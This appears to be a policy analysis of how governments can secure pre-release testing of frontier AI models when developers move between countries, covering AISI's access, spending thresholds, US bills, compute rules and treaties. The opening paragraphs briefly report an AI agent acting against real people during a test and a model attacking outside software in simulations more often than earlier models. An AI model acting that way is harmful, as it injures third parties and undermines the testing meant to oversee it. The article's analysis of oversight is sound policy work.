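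In July, an AI agent acted against real people during an AISI test in which it had internet access and the filters were off. Officials who want to limit who handles a powerful hacking model could cite that incident as a security argument against AISI, though none is known to have done so. AISI published a list of security improvements on October 1, less than two weeks before news of the reversal.

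Voluntary access could also make an institute reluctant to criticize the companies it depends on. AISI's public record is fairly reassuring. On September 28, while its access was in doubt, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It still regained access to OpenAI's unreleased models. Outsiders cannot check whether it softened anything it did not publish.

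### What AISI could do without early access

If AISI lost early access, it could still test open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's permission. In July 2026 it found that recent Chinese open-weight models were about as good at cyberattacks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Based on those figures, AISI could study the hacking abilities of today's best closed models about six months late, by testing open models that had caught up with them. This would help the government plan its defenses, but it would not help anyone fix a closed model before release. The gap was also measured for cyberattacks, and may be different for biology or deceptive behavior. AISI could also buy access to publicly available closed models, but it would have to work around their filters, as attackers do.

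AISI would also learn little from any of this about models that developers use only internally. Even its current pre-release access usually depends on a company deciding that a model is nearly ready for others to use.

### How could a host country secure its access?

AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024. Staff there can meet developers' researchers easily and recruit from the same pool. But an office in California would not have protected AISI's access in 2026, because the June order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and the September request was about which government got the models first.

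Newton-Rex proposes a legal duty to submit models for testing, which would end Britain's dependence on developers' goodwill. Suppose country D requires every developer to give D's safety institute a new model 30 days before selling it there. Like other conditions on sales, this would work only if Pellam wanted to keep selling in D. GovAI found that developers have already held some models back from Britain without any such rule.

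The problem is harder if Pellam's home government forbids it to hand over the model. Pellam can't obey both governments, and it will usually obey the one that can arrest its executives. D would then lose access to the product as well as the chance to test it. Britain could not have used such a law to obtain Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic was not selling it there.

Britain could instead attach the duty to work done on its territory, such as research at Google's laboratory in King's Cross. A nearby laboratory would then help AISI because of the law rather than friendly relations. But the duty might cover only the part of a model that staff in London worked on, and it would give developers a reason to assign their most sensitive projects to other offices.

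The government has shown little desire for a confrontation. Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Burnham has since called for international agreement on AI safety and plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20. In October Narayan announced stricter rules for reporting AI-related security breaches at companies that run critical infrastructure, but these do not give AISI a right to test any company's models.

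Britain could also pay for access. Its agreement with Google DeepMind covers a possible version of Gemini for government departments, but states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company's bids for public contracts. This clause protects fair competition, but it also means that Google would not lose business under the agreement if it gave AISI a model late. By contrast, a contract to buy Gemini for government departments could require Google to give AISI each new version a month before release, and let the government withhold payment if Google missed the date. To stay within procurement law, the government would have to ask the same of every bidder.

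Anton Leicht's idea of trading data center capacity for access would give Britain a stronger threat, but the country has little capacity to trade and is slow to build more. The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which is meant to support British developers, might eventually lead to models that AISI can test without asking the US government, although the fund is very small compared with what American developers spend.

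A contract or a compute deal would mainly protect AISI against a developer changing its mind. Neither would oblige the US government to allow the transfer, and supply contracts commonly excuse the supplier when export rules prevent delivery.

To secure access to new models, Britain would need an agreement with Washington. The White House asked in September to test models first, which would still let Britain test them later, so the two governments could agree on an order and a time limit. For instance, CAISI might have the first two weeks with a new model and AISI the next two, or they could test together as they did in 2024. The United States could still break the agreement in a crisis, but it would have more reason to keep it if AISI's staff were doing tests that CAISI, with its much smaller budget, could not do alone.

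## Which kinds of rules still work after a company moves?

Britain has no rule requiring developers to give AISI new models, so the institute's access depends on agreements with companies and with Washington. A government writing such a rule has to decide what brings a company under it, such as a sale, a laboratory or an amount of spending, and that choice determines which moves would take Pellam outside the rule. The table assumes that Pellam changes one thing at a time and keeps its other connections with the country.

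| What brings Pellam under the rule | What defeats the rule | What the rule survives |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a model in the country | Leaving the market, or using the model only internally | A new legal seat, leaders or training abroad |
| Spending on AI in the country | Moving enough of the spending abroad | A new legal seat, leaving the market |
| Spending on AI worldwide | Cutting every connection with the country | Any move that leaves one connection in place |
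| Working in a laboratory in the country | Moving the work to another laboratory | A new legal seat, leaving the market |
| Renting compute from a provider the country regulates | Changing providers, or buying chips | A new legal seat, leaders abroad, leaving the market |
| Accepting a public contract, subsidy or lease | Giving up the benefit and paying any penalty | Any move that the contract covers |
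| Causing harm in the country | Keeping no assets where courts can seize them | Most moves, but only after the harm |

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most laws on frontier AI apply to models above a certain size or to particular uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the paper shortly after Ball joined the White House science office.

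Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must be aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. A legislature could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to its danger. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at math and coding but was almost certainly below California's threshold.

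Training compute is also hard to count. A run may fail and restart, or a developer may use one model to write training data for another. If two states count such compute differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Developers would also have a reason to keep each model just under the compute threshold.

A law could apply to models with dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Some risks don't come from a single model. For example, a spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

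Regulating how AI is used has different problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment of the algorithm that showed people the ad. Customers also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

The paper compares AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. By contrast, drug regulators approve each drug separately, because a pill already on sale usually doesn't become more dangerous when its maker changes something.

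The proposal leaves the duties open. They could range from disclosure to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants. A developer might have to report regularly on any major new abilities in the models it is training, storing or using. Regulators would then not need to define a "new model", and the duty would also cover internal deployment.

### Can a company stay under the threshold?

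A developer could divide its research among several companies so that each spends less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labor and banking law. There are also so few frontier developers that such a split would be easy to spot.

This is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for bookkeeping. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could avoid oversight if they were allowed to leave out repeated computations and abandoned versions of a model. A spending threshold has the same weakness. Google, for example, uses its chips for search, advertising and AI research, and its accountants have some choice about how to divide the cost among them.

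Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for AI systems behind the frontier. They argue that the biggest developers would still need special rules because the newest risks would appear there first. This argument supports the proposal as one law among several, but a country worried about cheap open-weight models would need other measures.

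*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, makes the case for compute thresholds. It describes compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and says the thresholds could fit with rules on computing infrastructure. Ease of measurement matters more when a company moves. The operator of a data center in C can estimate how much computing Pellam used there, but cannot know what Pellam spent on researchers in B.

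### Whose spending, and where?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold identifies which companies are big enough to regulate, but they do not discuss companies that move abroad. A country still needs a legal basis for jurisdiction over those companies, and the law has to specify which spending counts toward the threshold.

Suppose Pellam spends €4 billion a year on AI development, of which €2.9 billion goes to compute in C and €1.1 billion to researchers in B. If B regulates companies that spend more than €1 billion within its borders, Pellam can avoid regulation by moving €200 million of work abroad. If B instead counts the group's worldwide spending, Pellam would still be above the threshold after that move, and B could keep regulating it as long as Pellam's executives or some of its researchers stayed in B.

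D could also use the worldwide threshold and then ask about models that Pellam uses only internally. But its power would still depend on Pellam wanting to sell in D.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed three major laws on frontier AI. The earliest, the FRONTIER Act, uses a version of the spending threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, so some of the details below may change.

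The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not depend on where the company is incorporated or where it did the training.

Most of the regular duties, such as yearly audits, fall on large frontier developers. A company is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. That spending threshold is about a third of the yearly rate in the Carnegie proposal. A stricter tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

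These definitions leave some gaps. A laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing would never count as large, no matter how much it spent. The bill defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control, so a literal reading might exclude a subsidiary that Pellam owned directly, although this is probably a drafting mistake. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law might not cover a foreign developer that found a much cheaper way to train models.

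A law that refers to "foreign commerce" may also cover less activity abroad than the phrase suggests. US courts presume that a law does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court held in 1991, and repeated in 2010, that a general reference to foreign commerce is not enough. A court would probably let the United States regulate models that a Norwegian developer sells to Americans, but it might not let the government regulate that developer's training in Norway for customers in Norway. Congress could avoid much of this doubt by stating which activities abroad the law covers.

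The bill's strongest power is an emergency order. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

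If Pellam's executives worked in San Francisco, the secretary could order them to stop a training run in Norway and prosecute them if they refused. If the executives had also moved abroad, the order would mostly protect the American market.

The July bill would also have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials had used those grounds to justify an order like the one against Anthropic in June, it would have come with a hearing and an expiry date. But they might have avoided these requirements by citing a different reason.

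Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like other rules on sales, it would not cover a model that Pellam used only internally.

The SAFE AI Act is less exposed to that problem. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published a discussion draft on December 2 (Targeted News Service). As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or public use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer could increase its capabilities or the resources it puts into new models.

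Those powers are strongest over companies that do their research in the United States. If Pellam moved its laboratory to Norway, American evaluators could not work there without Norway's consent. Pellam's managers could still give the evaluators access over the internet, and would have to if the managers remained in San Francisco and the law covered the work.

The United States has inspected foreign workplaces before by making inspection a condition of access to American markets. The Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories abroad and can keep their products out of the country if the owners refuse. Under a 2020 law, Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges if US inspectors could not examine their auditors' work. China agreed to the inspections in August 2022 after resisting for years, and they took place in Hong Kong. Congress could make a similar demand of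 AI laboratories, but it would work only on developers that needed American customers or investors.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability can work better than inspection after a company moves, because the injured person can sue where the harm happened. Foreign courts are also more willing to enforce an award of damages than a regulator's fine. But compensation comes only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any developer could pay.

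Most of the SAFE draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI. That delay would also give a developer most of the time it needs to build a large data center in the United Arab Emirates.

The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". A developer that moved from California to Texas would still have to meet a federal minimum.

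### Making others enforce the rule

A government that has no power over a developer may still have power over the companies the developer depends on. C could forbid data center operators from renting large amounts of compute to any developer that has not registered with C's safety institute. This would go further than the United States' 2024 proposal to have operators check customers' identities, because operators would have to turn some customers away.

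Pellam could respond by renting compute in another country. Only the United States could easily enforce its rules there, through the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. But Pellam could still rent from a non-American provider or buy its own chips. A rule for cloud providers would also not cover Google's own models unless it applied to companies that use their own compute.

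D could place a similar duty on customers by forbidding its banks and hospitals to use models from unregistered developers. Large organizations would mostly obey, but people using a foreign chatbot at home probably would not, and D would have trouble finding them.

### Conditions that a company accepts

A government can use a contract to restrict a company's conduct abroad without a dispute over jurisdiction, because the company has agreed to the terms. Under a 2022 US law, companies that took subsidies for American chip factories accepted ten-year limits on expanding production in China. The government can demand the subsidies back from any company that breaks those limits.

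A company can still leave if it is willing to pay. In 2020 Ohio made General Motors repay $28 million in tax credits for closing a car factory it had agreed to keep open, but the factory stayed closed.

C could do the same with land or electricity. It might give Pellam a quick grid connection in return for early access to every model it trains anywhere, and hold a €200 million deposit from Pellam in a local bank. If Pellam moved its training abroad and stopped sharing its models, C could keep the deposit without asking a foreign court for help. Many governments already make mining companies set aside money to clean up a site in case they abandon it.

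The deposit has to be large compared with what Pellam would gain by breaking its promise. Country C must also have something Pellam wants, but a competing country may offer land and power with no conditions.

Government buyers can include safety terms in their contracts, but they may also want fewer safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about the company's limits on military uses. A developer that depends heavily on one government's money could find it harder to keep safeguards that government dislikes.

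### Accepting each other's tests

A developer gains less by moving if the countries it might move to have agreed on common rules. One form of this is mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's tests. If B's institute had tested Pellam's model, D would allow the model to be sold without testing it again. Pellam would save money, and small countries would have a better chance of keeping developers in their markets. If Pellam then moved to a country outside the arrangement, it would need to have its model tested by D.

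US and EU regulators began relying on each other's inspections of drug factories in 2017. The EU AI Act lets foreign bodies certify some "high-risk" AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but its rules on general-purpose models have no similar provision.

Governments would first have to agree on which models to test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's for frontier models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge further. It wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and could be updated as the technology changes.

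Recognition also spreads one regulator's mistakes. Aviation authorities have traditionally relied heavily on the regulator in the country where a plane was built. US regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and other countries largely accepted the result. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again. A country that accepted another institute's AI tests would be wise to keep the power to run its own.

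### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

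A company's own promise has one advantage over a national law, since Anthropic would have made the same commitment wherever it had its headquarters. But nobody can enforce it, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a developer decide not to test. The absence of the United States and China is a bigger problem, because most frontier developers are based in one or the other. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from AISI, a voluntary promise to foreign governments would have been a weak reason to refuse.

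The incident alerts may be more useful than the testing promise. The EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, and a working alert system should be faster than that. Governments have made binding agreements on alerts in other fields. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union kept quiet until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had agreed on a convention that obliges a state to tell others about a nuclear accident that could affect them. With AI, the victims might not know where an attack came from, so governments would depend more on the developer's honesty.

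### Could a treaty close the gaps?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. But governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. It would therefore do little about a dangerous model that Pellam kept inside the company.

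The global minimum tax is a better model for handling relocation. More than 130 countries backed the plan in 2021. If a large company pays less than 15% tax on its profits in one country, the country where its parent is based can collect the difference. If that country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can, so moving profits to a tax haven saves the company much less.

An AI treaty could work similarly. If B did not require Pellam to test its models, C could require the tests before training, and D could require them before sale. Pellam would gain little by moving from B to another lenient country.

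The tax also shows that a country can win an exemption for its own companies. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied parts of the plan to American companies. That June, the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to exempt American corporate groups from the plan's main rules. A treaty on frontier AI with the same exemption would not cover most of the companies it was meant to regulate.

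### The costs of reaching abroad

The farther a country's rules reach, the more likely they are to conflict with another country's. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted files that its customers stored online, reportedly including customers abroad. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from Britain, which left people there with less protection. In August the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission warned American technology companies that weakening their users' security for a foreign government could break US law. Britain later reportedly replaced the order with one limited to British users.

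Governments also retaliate on behalf of their companies. Canada planned to tax large technology companies on revenue from Canadian users. President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax on June 27, 2025, and Canada abandoned it two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. A country that hopes to host AI data centers has to take the chip threat seriously.

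Companies may withdraw from a market, fully or in part. In 2023 Canada required large platforms to pay news publishers for content. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. News was easy for Meta to give up but more important to Google's search engine. An AI developer might make the same calculation for each of its products.

Companies can also ignore some rules with little consequence because nobody can check whether they comply. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published a paper arguing that governments can regulate AI use at home much more easily than frontier development around the world, partly because verification is difficult.

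Enforcement also takes staff. The July FRONTIER Act would have given a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticized the bill for doing little to set up the office that would carry it out. If a regulator can't check whether foreign developers comply, those that do will pay for tests and audits that their less honest competitors skip.
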